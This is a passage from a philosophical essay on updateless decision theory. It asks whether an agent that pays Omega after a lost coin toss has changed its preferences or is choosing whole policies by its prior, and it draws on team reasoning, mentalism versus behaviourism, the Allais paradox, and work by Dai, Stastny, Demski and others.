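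Some readers doubted that the theory needed correcting. One pointed out that an agent using the first version would succeed if it happened to have the right hunches about how its outputs were linked. Another called this cheating, because it builds the solution into the agent's hunches without explaining where they come from.

Another example shows that Dai's correction can help even when players don't have to choose between equilibria. An experimenter tells each of two players which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. Both players win $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Ordinary updating players will obey, since obeying is better whatever the other player does. But suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove about the payoff if everyone who receives its instruction obeys. Under the first version of the theory, it can't prove what the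 payoff would be, because that also depends on a player whose instruction may differ. Comparing whole mappings from instructions to actions solves this problem too.

Dai's copies have no indexical preferences, and learning more about the world would not help them. They fail under the first version and succeed under the second, though their values are the same in both. This is good evidence that choosing policies involves something besides concern for other selves.

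Labels that distinguish the copies also matter. The economist Itzhak Gilboa models the absent-minded driver as two agents, either of whom may act first. As Piccione and Rubinstein note, this game has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, higher than that of any plan available to the driver. He can't use it because he can't tell at an intersection which agent he is.

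### Hi-Lo and team reasoning

Game theorists call the game with two buttons Hi-Lo. Two players each choose High or Low. Both do well if both choose High, less well if both choose Low, and get nothing if their choices differ. Almost everyone thinks High is the rational choice, but the usual theory implies only that each player should choose High if she thinks the other probably will.

Hi-Lo is a central example in the economist Michael Bacharach's *Beyond Individual Choice*, which Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden edited and published in 2006, after his death. The players' concern for each other doesn't explain why they choose High. If each player values the other's winnings as much as her own, payoffs of 10 and 5 become 20 and 10, and the game is still Hi-Lo. The players' interests already coincided, so making them more altruistic doesn't change the problem.

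Bacharach, Sugden and Gold propose that players sometimes reason as a team. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", works out which combination of choices is best for the group, and then does her part in it. On this account the players don't need new payoffs, because the agent changes from the individual to the team. Gold has used the same idea to explain self-control, treating one person's successive selves as a team.

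An updateless agent reasons much like a team reasoner when it finds the best policy and then looks up the action that policy assigns to it. The analogy supports the view that the agent's values stay fixed, since a team reasoner in Hi-Lo ranks the outcomes exactly as an individual reasoner does.

Bacharach also allows for members who fail to reason as part of the team. Suppose that each of the two selves in the card game reasons as a team member with probability w and otherwise presses B. A plan for the team members to press A is worth

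10w² + 5(1 − w)²

while a plan for everyone to press B is worth 5. Pressing A is the better plan only if w is above two thirds. But once the plan to press A is in place, a team member who treats the other self's choice as fixed has reason to follow it whenever w is above one third. Between those figures, A is the stable but inferior choice. A good rule for choosing plans must therefore do more than pick the combination with the largest prize.

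### Whether similar reasoning closes the gap

An obvious reply is that two selves of the same agent are not strangers. If they run the same reasoning and the colour of the card makes no difference to it, they will press the same button. The red self should then compare 10 with 5 and press A. More generally, for an evidential agent, A is better when

10 × P(other presses A | I press A) > 5 × P(other presses B | I press B)

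If pressing B makes it 99 per cent likely that the other self presses B, then pressing A must make it more than 49.5 per cent likely that the other self presses A.

This reply works fully for the absent-minded driver. Oesterheld explains in the comments on *CDT=EDT=UDT* that an evidential driver with suitable beliefs calculates exactly the value the plan had at the start. The driver therefore continues with probability 2/3 in the original problem and never exits in Dai's version.

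Concern for other selves isn't enough to coordinate Dai's numbered copies, who need to make different choices from one another. Dai concludes in the same discussion that causal agents can't coordinate even selves who make the same observation. Evidential agents of Oesterheld's kind can coordinate those selves, but not selves who make different observations. The first version of updateless theory can probably coordinate some selves who make different observations, while others seem to need the second version.

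Counting more correlations does not always help either. Oesterheld's proof covers only dependence between selves who make the same observation. In the comments on Taylor's post, Oesterheld reports that Conitzer had shown the result fails if the agent also counts dependence between selves whose observations differ but whose situations are otherwise symmetrical.

The two selves could also coordinate through an earlier plan. If the agent decided before the toss to press A on either card, the red self remembers this and can reasonably expect the green self to remember it too. Pressing A is then best by the red self's own standards. Hedden could accept this explanation, because the memory is only evidence about what the other self will do. But an agent that first hears of the game after seeing its card has no such memory, and an updateless agent presses A even then.

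### Whether a rule for choosing equilibria is a preference

Updating selves could instead adopt the rule of following the stable policy with the highest value under the prior. The best policy is always stable for selves with common concerns, so the rule selects it. Updating selves would then do whatever an updateless agent does, provided they also have the right caring weights, suitable beliefs about their influence, and a common way of breaking ties.

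The rule is a substantial addition. Tewolde and colleagues prove that deciding whether a forgetful agent has a stable policy worth at least a given amount is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. For many such problems, finding a stable policy of any value seems to be easier, and the extra difficulty comes from looking for a good one.

The selves must also agree on how to compare policies. A commenter on Taylor's post points out that a stable policy can be worse by the prior but look better to an agent that has made a particular observation. Selves who each picked the stable policy that looked best after their own observation might pick different ones. The rule avoids this by having them all compare whole policies by the prior, which is just what an updateless agent does.

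Someone who regards updateless choice as a disguised change of preferences could say that adopting the rule is a further change. But that change could not just be a taste for pressing A. If the agent valued pressing A for its own sake at more than 5, it would press A even when it expected the other self to press B. If Omega then swapped the two prizes, the same taste could keep both selves pressing A for 5 when pressing B would get them 10.

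A desire to do one's part in the best policy would work in both versions. But the agent can't tell which act would satisfy this desire until it has compared the policies, so it still needs the comparison and a rule for making it. The desire is close to the motive of McAllister's deontologist.

The rule also differs from a caring weight because it can't explain why an agent pays Omega. It doesn't determine whether a loss in one world is worth a gain in another. That question doesn't arise in the card game, where both selves already agree that 10 is better than 5 and neither has to sacrifice anything to get 10.

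One contributor to the forum literature has proposed treating an agent's concern for its counterfactual selves as part of its values, and its ability to coordinate with them as a separate matter. All instances of the agent would share a fixed set of values that covers counterfactual worlds, but they could use different decision procedures and would coordinate as unrelated agents do.

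## What counts as a preference

Separating an agent's values from its way of coordinating requires knowing what makes something a value. On one view, a preference is a pattern in an agent's choices. On another, it is a state of mind that explains those choices. An agent that pays Omega after tails chooses differently from one that keeps its $100, so on the first view the two have different preferences by definition. On the second view, the claim that becoming updateless changes an agent's preferences could be false.

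### Patterns of choice and states of mind

In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) call these views behaviourism and mentalism. Behaviourists treat preferences and beliefs as constructs that redescribe behaviour. Mentalists think preferences and beliefs are real even though, like electrons, they are not directly observed. Behaviourism has long been out of favour in psychology and linguistics, but many economists still hold it. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, whom Dietrich and List criticise, maintain that two economic theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory.

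If behaviourists are right, "it picks policies by its prior" and "it updates, and cares about the heads world in proportion to the odds" state the same theory wherever they imply the same choices. We can then describe an updateless agent as an updating agent with unusual preferences, but we can equally well describe an updating agent with those preferences as updateless. Behaviourism therefore doesn't support the claim that the agent really has unusual preferences and that talk of policies merely hides them.

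Dietrich and List argue for mentalism by analogy with other sciences. Physicists provisionally accept that the particles in their best theories exist. The best economic theories describe agents by their beliefs, which represent the world, and their preferences, which motivate action, so economists should accept that these exist too, unless they doubt the theories. This is a good argument about shoppers and investors, whose behaviour economists have to explain, but it is weaker for updateless agents, since most of them are imaginary and no successful science describes them.

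Dietrich and List also distinguish the evidence for a theory from what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, an economist could use only choices as evidence and still hold that preferences are something more than choices.

Dietrich and List illustrate the difference with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A man takes the biggest apple when he is at home. As a dinner guest, he takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small one when the large one is gone. No ranking of the apples alone fits these choices. Perhaps he has complicated preferences about apples and the plates they come from, or follows a rule of politeness, or wants his host's good opinion. Dietrich and List think one of these explanations can be the correct one even if they all fit his choices. The explanations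 involve different mental processes, and if someone asked the guest why he chose as he did, his honest answer would depend on which explanation was correct.

An agent that pays Omega could be acting either out of concern for the version of itself that sees the coin land heads or on a rule about policies. On a mentalist view, the agent has acquired a new preference only if some internal state now motivates it to benefit that other version, or to do something else it didn't want to do before.

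*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, a reply to Dietrich and List, challenges this kind of mentalism by arguing that hypotheses about the roles of mental states reduce to hypotheses about how an agent is disposed to respond to its inputs. Updateless agents illustrate the difficulty because they can work out their policy in advance and then look up each act. Suppose one designer computes a table of acts from the prior, another computes the same table from odds-weighted preferences, and each installs only the finished table in a machine. The two machines are identical, so if roles are only links between observations and acts, nothing about either machine could make one designer's description the right one.

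Dietrich and List allow that playing a role may be evidence of a mental state without fully constituting that state. A mentalist can therefore say that these machines have neither kind of preference, and that only an agent that deliberates for itself could have one.

### The mother who tossed a coin

Economists argued about a similar problem twenty years before updateless theory. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, describes a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either one outright. The coin favours her daughter. Her son points out that she prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses because he has had his chance.

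The mother has the same options after the toss as before it, but she chooses differently. Machina doesn't think this makes her inconsistent. A risk someone has already run can still matter to them, much as a meal they have already eaten affects what they want next.

The mother violates separability, since her choice depends on more than what she can still bring about. Peter Hammond, another economist, defended separability under the name "consequentialism", though he didn't mean the moral theory of that name. Thoma examines his argument in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), using a puzzle by Maurice Allais in which someone draws one of a hundred lottery tickets at random.

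| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people prefer B to A but C to D. If they choose only after learning that the ticket is not among the first 89, both choices are between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Hammond's principle requires the same answer both times, so in one of the two problems these people will go against their original preference. With some technical assumptions, only people who maximise expected utility can always obey the principle and also carry out the plan they would have made in advance. Machina would let people who don't maximise expected utility choose differently in the two problems, because they faced different risks before learning about the ticket.

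An updateless agent violates Hammond's principle too, but it can maximise expected utility over policies from the start. People with Allais's preferences do not maximise expected utility if only money counts as an outcome.

Thoma asks whether people's attitudes to gambles are among their ends or only guide them towards outcomes they want. If these attitudes are ends, someone who departs from her plan after learning about the ticket may be pursuing her ends perfectly well. If only outcomes are ends, departing from the plan can serve her ends badly, but she could stick to it without changing her preferences. Thoma concludes that Hammond's argument fails on both views, without choosing between them.

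The same distinction applies to an updateless agent's ranking of policies. The agent pays Omega whether following the best policy is one of its ends or it ranks policies only as ways of getting money. Becoming updateless may give it a new end in the first case, but its ends can stay the same in the second.

### Writing the past into the outcome

One can make the mother consistent by describing her options more fully. "My daughter has the treat" and "my daughter has the treat after a fair draw" are different outcomes, and handing over the treat brings about the second only after the toss. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson explain why she shouldn't toss again. If she did so when the coin favoured her daughter, her son's chance of getting the treat would be three quarters and her daughter's one quarter. They think a fair chance can benefit even the child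 who loses, and the mother would destroy that benefit by going back on the result.

Bradley and Stefánsson describe two ways to model this. If outcomes include only who gets the treat, the mother violates Hammond's principle, but for a good reason. If outcomes also include the fair draw, she satisfies it formally, though perhaps not in spirit.

The same can be done for Omega by distinguishing two outcomes on tails:

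- The agent has lost $100, and would have received $10,000 on heads.
- The agent has kept its $100, and would have received nothing on heads.

An updating agent that prefers the first outcome, and thinks its act determines which one is actual, will pay even though it is certain that the coin landed tails. This resembles the fine-grained approach to plans that Gustafsson rejects, except that the outcome includes a policy's result in another world instead of loyalty to a plan.

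Bradley and Stefánsson's account suggests that the agent might have that preference because it values having had a chance at the prize. But their account concerns objective chances, and Nesov stipulated that Omega's coin is deterministic, so heads never had an objective chance of one half, even though the agent was uncertain about the outcome. The agent would have to value a chance in some weaker sense, or care directly about the version of itself that sees heads.

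*Who Are I* (2021), a paper on time inconsistency, points out that for any strategy an agent commits to at the start, one can find later preferences that make the strategy optimal. The caring weight supplies such preferences for an updateless agent by working backward from its strategy. Since one can do this for any strategy, being able to do it for an updateless agent is no evidence about what that agent wants.

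Lara Buchak's theory of risk raises the same problem. It allows a rational agent to give the better results of a gamble less weight than their probabilities. Suppose such an agent values an even chance of 20 or 100 units at 40, although the expected value is 60. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) considers treating a result as a different outcome depending on the gamble that produced it. Getting 20 from this gamble could then count as 30 and getting 100 could count as 50, which average to 40. The agent would value the 20 more than a guaranteed 20 because she also had a chance of more, and the 100 less than a guaranteed 100 because she was lucky to get it.

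Buchak distinguishes attitudes to risk from both beliefs and utilities. On her view, they concern how people pursue their ends, and two people with the same ends and beliefs may differ in how much risk they accept. If that is right, a stable pattern of choice can come from something that is neither a belief nor a desire. Choosing policies by the prior could be another such pattern.

### The cost of unlimited redescription

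In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome shows that a requirement of consistency rules nothing out if one can divide outcomes without limit. He imagines Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look circular, but Maurice can say that staying at home is a different outcome when he has turned down a mountaineering trip, because then it is cowardly. Anyone with circular preferences could make some such distinction.

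Buchak raises the same worry about defending expected utility theory by redescribing outcomes. If the outcomes include every concern about how risks are arranged, any choice can maximise expected utility, and the theory no longer rules out any combination of choices.

If any change in an agent's choices can be described as a change in its preferences, then becoming updateless changes an agent's preferences. But so does learning to play chess, since the learner now prefers different moves in the same positions. In this sense, the claim doesn't distinguish updateless agents from anyone who has learned to choose better.

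Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. In the Omega case, we can therefore count what would have happened to the payer on heads as part of the outcome only if it can be rational for her to care about it. If Christiano is right that a rational mind could either care about this or not, Broome's restriction lets us describe the payer as caring, though it doesn't show that she does. Someone who thinks it is irrational to care about an unrealised self must explain the payment in another way, or call it a mistake.

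Bradley and Stefánsson are also cautious about using the past to justify a choice. They discuss an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or green in unknown proportions. Many people like to bet on red because they know its chance is one third. If they then learn that the ball will be red or black, the chance of red could be anything from one third to one. Bradley and Stefánsson see no lasting benefit in keeping to a bet just because its chance used to be known. In the mother's case, by contrast, going back on the toss would take away a fair chance she had given her children.

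By their standard, someone who says the updateless agent values the past differently has to identify what it gains on tails by paying. It isn't enough that one can include the policy in the outcome.

### Using further choices as evidence

Two explanations may fit the same choices in one situation but predict different choices elsewhere. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, used this to study how people divide lottery tickets. Suppose one of twenty tickets will win a prize for one of two equally deserving households. Household A already has the ten red tickets, and most people give all ten blue ones to household B. If they then learn that the winning ticket is blue, most want to split the blue tickets equally. Before the colour is known, a plan to revise the split in this way gives A a 75 per cent chance of winning.

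This kind of reversal was the most common pattern in a laboratory experiment. Andreoni and colleagues considered two explanations. People might want at each stage to make the households' chances equal from then on, even though this upsets the balance they wanted earlier. Or they might have a constant preference for a simple rule, such as treating people equally when only luck has put one ahead.

The two explanations predict different responses to an offer of commitment. People who foresee that they will depart from their own plan should want to commit in advance, while people who follow the rule should want to stay free to apply it later. About 40 per cent of participants strictly preferred commitment and about 30 per cent preferred flexibility. But those who tended to switch were more likely than others to want flexibility, and many of those who chose commitment may only have wanted to avoid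 answering twice.

The researchers also asked participants to plan their later choices. Many planned to begin with equal chances overall and then divide the tickets equally if a blue one won. Participants differed, but Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude was a constant preference for simple rules.

An apparent change of preference can therefore come from a constant preference for a rule. Someone who keeps her $100 after tails might have stopped caring about the heads world, or she might always have followed a rule against paying when she gets nothing back. Before the toss, an ordinary updating agent would want to bind itself to pay, but someone who values the rule for its own sake might refuse, even though she would give up a chance of $10,000.

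A behaviourist can accept all of this, because the researchers still used choices as evidence. It is harder to distinguish between explanations that predict the same choice in every case.

### Probability and value

Dai read the prior as a set of caring weights, but left open whether anyone could distinguish these weights from beliefs by looking at choices. Economists have a general result about this for state-dependent utility, where an outcome's value depends on which possible world is actual. An umbrella, for instance, is worth more in the rain.

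Suppose an agent ranks options by

Σ P(w) × V(a, w)

where P(w) is the probability of world w and V(a, w) is the value of option a in that world. Now replace P with any other probabilities Q that give a positive probability to the same worlds, and replace V(a, w) with

[P(w) / Q(w)] × V(a, w)

In every world, the new probability times the new value equals the old probability times the old value, so every option keeps the same score and the agent makes the same choices. The table shows this calculation for a policy of paying Omega.

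| Chance of heads | Value of the $10,000 on heads | Value of losing $100 on tails | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| 0.9 | about 5,556 | −500 | 4,950 |
| 0.1 | 50,000 | about −56 | 4,950 |

People usually remove this ambiguity by assuming that an outcome is equally valuable in every state, but an agent's choices can't show that this assumption is true. So if an agent always ranks policies in this way, we can't tell from its choices whether its weights are beliefs, concerns or a mixture of the two.

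The result does not show that an updateless agent is really an updating agent with different values. An updating agent that has seen tails gives heads a probability of zero, so it has no reason to pay, however much it values the prize in heads. To represent it as paying, one has to count the heads self's prize as part of the value of the tails world. That means redescribing the outcomes, which raises the problems that Broome and Buchak identify.

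Paying Omega also doesn't show that an agent doubts what it has seen. Suppose the coin lands tails, and someone then offers an updateless agent a bet that pays $1,000 if the coin landed heads and costs $1 if it landed tails. No predictor is involved, and nobody would have offered the bet after heads. A policy of accepting can only lose money, so the agent refuses, as it would if it were certain of tails. An observer who inferred the agent's beliefs from such bets would think it had updated, while one who inferred them from its payment to Omega might think it hadn't.

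Some updateless agents value options in a way that can't be written as a sum of probabilities times values. Wei Dai gives an example with three boxes. One contains an apple and another an orange, and both are free. The third costs a penny and contains an apple or an orange, depending on a coin toss. An agent that maximises expected utility and cares only about fruit and money never chooses the third box, because the average of two values can't exceed the larger one. But Dai's original theory allows an agent to want an apple in one possible world and an orange in the other, and to pay a penny for that combination. Dai says such an agent has no belief about which of the two worlds is real.

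Readers objected that an ordinary agent might choose the third box because it likes opaque boxes. Dai answered that the box was only a way of presenting the problem, and that three identical buttons could be used instead. A reader then pointed out that the buttons would be in different places, and that an agent can prefer the one on the right. If every such preference is allowed, no example could show that an agent's values can't be separated from its beliefs.

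### Goals and planning methods

Interpreting an agent's choices also requires separating what it wants from how it pursues it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, 2018) represents an agent by a reward function, which gives its goals, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. An observer can see at most the policy, and many combinations of planner and reward function produce the same one. The table applies this idea to an agent that pays Omega.

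| Planner | Goal |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best policy by the prior | have money |
| Updates, then chooses the best act, counting logical dependence | have money, and have the heads self receive money, weighted by the odds |
| Chooses the worst policy by the prior | lose money |
| Follows a fixed list of acts, whatever its goal | anything |
| Chooses whatever act is most rewarding now | do what is on the list |

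The last three descriptions seem absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest description that fits doesn't reliably exclude them. Take the shortest program that specifies a planner and goal with the right policy. A few extra instructions can turn it into a program that computes the policy and then treats following it as the agent's only goal. This absurd description is therefore at most slightly more complicated than the simplest one. They also argue that the correct description of a human is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to separate people's values from their biases.

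When choices alone can't separate two explanations, Dietrich and List recommend looking for other kinds of evidence. They say that even if this fails, Occam's razor favours a theory that explains the observations without positing too much or too little. But if simplicity means the length of a program, Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that it can't separate competing descriptions of an agent's goals and planner when the only evidence is behaviour. Observing more choices doesn't help either, since all these descriptions imply the same complete policy.

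Their result counts equally against both sides, because we can't tell from the payment whether the agent updates or chooses policies by its prior. Someone who infers that the agent cares about its heads self has assumed that it updates, and someone who infers that it cares only about money has assumed that it doesn't.

One of the two may still be right. Armstrong and Mindermann think that an observer has to add assumptions about what people value and how they reason. We make such assumptions all the time. If a woman hands Omega $100 and complains, we assume that she minds losing the money, rather than that she wants to lose it and plans badly. Such assumptions also help in ordinary cases of concern for others, where people can usually tell us whom they are trying to help. The assumptions help less with unrealised selves, because people may have no settled idea of what it would mean to care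 about them.

### Whether the dispute is about words

In his interview with Wiblin, Christiano said he thinks the dispute over updating is largely semantic. He thinks causal decision theorists wouldn't recommend building an AI that uses causal decision theory, because that would have bad consequences. He also thinks most of them would agree that they should stop themselves from taking the acts they consider right, if they could. He concludes that the two sides mostly disagree about how to use words like "right" and which questions are interesting.

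DiGiovanni's position fits this description fairly well, since he rejects updateless theory only as a standard of rational choice and accepts that believing in it can be useful. Christiano also mentions a substantive disagreement about how seriously the traveller at the cash machine should take the possibility that the driver is only imagining him.

His remark is about the word "right", so someone could accept it and still ask whether an agent's preferences change when it becomes updateless. Dai's argument that the dispute isn't mostly semantic does concern preferences. He says that someone with indexical values would have an incentive to edit them out. Even after agreeing on what to call those values, that person would still have to decide whether to edit them out.

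Once we know completely how an agent works, any remaining question about its preferences may be verbal. Suppose we know that the agent is certain the coin landed tails, compares policies by its prior, and has no other motive for paying. Suppose we also know how it would choose in every other case. A behaviourist may say that its preferences differ from an updating agent's, and a mentalist may say that they don't. They agree about what the agent will do and how it reaches its decisions, and disagree only about whether to call its way of ranking policies a preference.

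Nobody has such a complete account of a human being. If a person pays Omega, we can still ask whether she acts from concern for an unrealised self, loyalty to a past self or a belief about rational choice. These are different states of mind, and evidence such as her stated reasons may help distinguish them.

Behaviourism also gives little help to someone deciding whether to become updateless. She already knows that she would then choose differently after tails. She wants to know whether she would have to give up anything she cares about, and she cannot learn that from any description of her future choices unless she also knows what she cares about now.

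## Cases in which a changed goal and a kept policy come apart

An agent's stated reasons are one kind of evidence about why it pays Omega. Another is what it does when the game changes. Four agents that all pay in the standard game may act differently in other versions:

- The updateless agent picks the best policy by its prior and follows it.
- The carer updates, but values what happens to its counterfactual selves in proportion to the prior odds. It also counts logical or evidential dependence, since otherwise its concern would give it no reason to pay.
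- The late committer was an ordinary updating agent until some date. It then committed itself to acting as it would, on that date, have wished to bind itself to act.
- The loyal agent does what its past self would have wanted, because it wants to keep faith with that self, as Schmied's man does with the bomb.

Julian Stastny, in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, asks what could lead someone who wasn't born updateless to act that way. His four motivations are late commitment, concern for counterfactual worlds, the suspicion that one is inside Omega's simulation, and dissatisfaction with every other decision theory, which might lead someone to adopt updateless theory outright. He finds that these motivations lead to different acts in some cases, so a person's reason for becoming updateless affects what she will do.

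### A prediction that came first

Suppose Omega makes its prediction on Monday. On Tuesday, a woman who has always been an ordinary updating agent makes a late commitment. On Wednesday, Omega tosses the coin, gets tails, asks her for $100 and tells her that it made its prediction on Monday.

Stastny points out that her answer depends on which theory she held on Tuesday. If she was a causal decision theorist, she refuses, because nothing she did on Tuesday could have caused Monday's prediction and so she had no reason to commit to paying in such a case. If she was an evidential decision theorist, she can pay, because her commitment was evidence about what Omega had predicted. Even weak evidence can be enough, since with the usual stakes, committing is worthwhile if it raises her probability that Omega predicted payment by more than one percentage point.

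Now suppose that she came to care about her counterfactual selves on Tuesday instead. If Omega is accurate, it foresaw what she would do with her new values, and her answer on Wednesday is still linked to the prediction. She therefore pays, as the updateless agent does, and as she would have if her values had changed before Monday. A causal reasoner with the same new values would refuse, whether her values changed on Tuesday or before Monday.

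The loyal agent has to decide which of her past selves to be loyal to. On Sunday, even a causal reasoner would have wanted to bind herself to pay, because doing so would have influenced the prediction, but on Tuesday she would not have wanted to. She pays if she is loyal to her Sunday self and keeps the money if she is loyal only to her Tuesday self.

The timing of the prediction therefore distinguishes some kinds of late commitment and loyalty from others, but it doesn't distinguish choosing according to the prior from caring about counterfactual selves.

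### Born into the game

An agent might also come into existence already facing Omega and knowing that the coin landed tails. It could commit on the spot, but the best commitment it can make, given what it knows, does not include paying. Stastny concludes that late commitment gives it no reason to pay. Loyalty gives it no reason either, because it has no past self to be loyal to.

The updateless agent pays, and so does the carer. Stastny adds that the carer should pay only if it gives enough credence to there being a world where it was born into the other branch. If it values its heads self's money as much as its own, but only if that self exists, it should pay when its credence is above 1 per cent. A caring weight in the sense used so far doesn't require this belief.

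Even a causal reasoner may pay if it suspects that it is Omega's simulation. But Stastny sees several difficulties with relying on this suspicion. Simulating a powerful mind takes a lot of computation, so Omega might run a simplified version that gives different answers. Omega could also simulate the agent with a different goal, such as wanting staplers when the real agent wants paperclips. Omega can still learn how the agent's algorithm responds to the request. But if the real agent knows how Omega works, it can infer from its desire for paperclips that it isn't the simulation. The simulated agent, meanwhile, doesn't want to obtain paperclips for anyone, so neither has a causal reason to pay. The updateless agent and the carer can still pay, because they need only a link between their answer and the simulation's.

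An agent who commits late is in a similar position to the hypothetical agent who meets Omega at birth, with respect to whatever she knew when she committed. If she had already seen how the coin landed, her commitment doesn't require her to ignore it. Stastny regards late commitment as relatively unproblematic for this reason. But it can't justify being updateless about any fact the agent starts out knowing, whereas concern for counterfactual worlds can, at least when the fact is empirical.

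This case separates late commitment and loyalty from the other two motives. It leaves the carer and the updateless agent doing the same thing.

### A digit of pi

Now suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, as in Soto's mugging, with the usual stakes. An odd digit counts as heads and an even digit as tails, and the digit is even.

The late committer pays if she committed before learning the digit. Stastny notes that such a committer can use the probabilities she gave to mathematical claims when she committed. The loyal agent pays if its past self didn't know the digit. The updateless agent pays if its prior gives an odd digit a high enough probability.

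The carer has more difficulty. When a coin lands tails, the self who saw heads might at least have existed. But no possible world has an odd digit in that place, so the carer would have to value what happens in an impossible world. Stastny thinks such preferences make no sense.

He suggests one way around this. There may be possible worlds where Omega made the opposite bet, offering the prize if the digit is even. An agent there calculates the digit, finds it has won, and gets $10,000 if it would have paid after losing. If the carer's choice is linked to that agent's, and the carer values that world more than a hundredth as much as its own, the carer should pay. But Omega might choose its bets by a fixed rule, in which case no possible world contains the opposite bet.

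A reader of Stastny's post proposed another approach, which treats the problem as a negotiation among three agents. The first knows that the digit is even, the second "knows" that it is odd, and the third doesn't know. The first might dismiss the second as impossible, but it has reason to take the third seriously, and the third has to take both of the others seriously. The first therefore has an indirect reason to consider the second. This seems closer to staying loyal to an ignorant past self than to caring about an impossible one, since the first agent considers the impossible self only because an ignorant agent would.

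The updateless agent also has to explain why its prior gives weight to impossible hypotheses, which Stastny says needs a justification. Someone who knows the digit can say that the agent wins by keeping the $100. One answer is that it is ordinary to be unsure about the trillionth digit of pi, and a person can be unsure without thinking that there is a world where it is odd. The probabilities the agent uses were reasonable before it did the calculation.

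But an agent is always calculating something, so it must decide how early a stage of its thinking to use. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) warn in *Understanding Trust* that in a leading model of reasoning about mathematics, an agent's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it hasn't had time to make them coherent. A policy based on those beliefs would be largely arbitrary. If the agent uses a later stage instead, it looks much like a late committer whose commitment date is a point in its calculations. An agent that has always known the digit has no earlier stage to use. Stastny suspects there is no compelling reason to be updateless about mathematical facts an agent knows from the start.

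The algebra of caring weights still works here: if the agent once gave each parity a probability of one half, we can give the odd world a weight of 1 and derive the payment. Whether this weight describes a preference depends on whether anyone can care about an impossible world. If no one can, the case distinguishes the two descriptions in principle, because an agent can keep to its policy and pay even though no intelligible goal of the carer's kind would lead it to. If someone can, the case distinguishes the updateless agent only from carers with no concern for impossible worlds. The metaphysics is unsettled. A comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* cites a 2023 draft by Soto that describes an apparent impossibility in taking updatelessness about logic literally.

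### Hypotheses the prior left out

So far the prior has covered every possibility that matters. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered. In their example, Alice plays Chicken, a game in which two players drive towards each other and each can swerve or dare. Her opponent is a predictor who moves first. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice would dare even after seeing it dare. A "crazy" predictor always dares. The table shows Alice's payoffs.

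| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 |

Alice has never thought of crazy predictors, so she adopts the policy of always daring. Then she sees the predictor dare, and it occurs to her that it might be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she keeps to her policy and probably crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what prior she should have had, given the possibilities she now recognises, and follows the policy that is best by that prior. If that prior gives the two types of predictor equal probability, always daring was worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. She should swerve whenever that prior gives a crazy predictor a probability above one tenth.

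Alice works out what probability she should have assigned to a crazy predictor before she saw anything. This differs from ordinary updating, in which she would raise that probability because she saw one dare.

An open-minded agent can be exploited. A normal predictor may foresee that if it dares, Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve. It then dares, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always protect an agent from this kind of exploitation and also always choose the best policy by the corrected prior. They prefer to choose the best policy. When a reader objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value, Macé and colleagues replied in the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness* that it gives up no expected value by the prior the agent now thinks it should have started with.

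If the weights are beliefs, Alice made a mistake, and correcting it needs no special explanation. If they are tastes, it is less clear what she should do. She can't simply keep her tastes as they were, because she had never thought about worlds with crazy predictors and her old list has no entry for them. She has to find out how much she cares about those worlds.

The two readings may also differ over how a discovery affects the old entries. Under one popular rule for beliefs, discovering a new possibility should leave the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged. Macé and colleagues mention critics who reject this as a general rule because a discovery can be evidence about how the old possibilities compare. Their objection makes sense for probabilities, but it is harder to see why learning that a third kind of world is possible should make someone care less about the first kind relative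 to the second.

But people do change what they care about after reflection. Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should also be open-minded about their values. In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of them adds that an agent might revise its prior because it has rethought the principles for setting priors, without discovering any new possibility. Someone could revise caring weights in much the same way.

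Demski's 2024 post of that name gives reasons to treat the prior as something an agent can get wrong. Suppose an agent on Earth initially thought it had an even chance of being in Lizard World, where the lizards value updating for its own sake and reward anyone whose policy elsewhere is to refuse Omega. If the reward is worth more than $4,950, the agent refuses Omega on Earth, and it may keep refusing all its life because of lizards it knows do not exist. Demski thinks that agents need broad priors to learn, and that these priors will contain many possibilities like this one.

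If the prior represents belief, this agent started with a bad one and should correct it. If it represents concern, the agent cares about how it does in Lizard World, and showing it that there are no lizards doesn't reveal an error. Demski leans towards the first reading. He imagines programming a machine with the human prior after narrowing it down to two candidates. We would want the machine to find out which was right rather than compromise between them forever. He concludes that people, who are still working out which prior to use, should likewise be willing to revise theirs.

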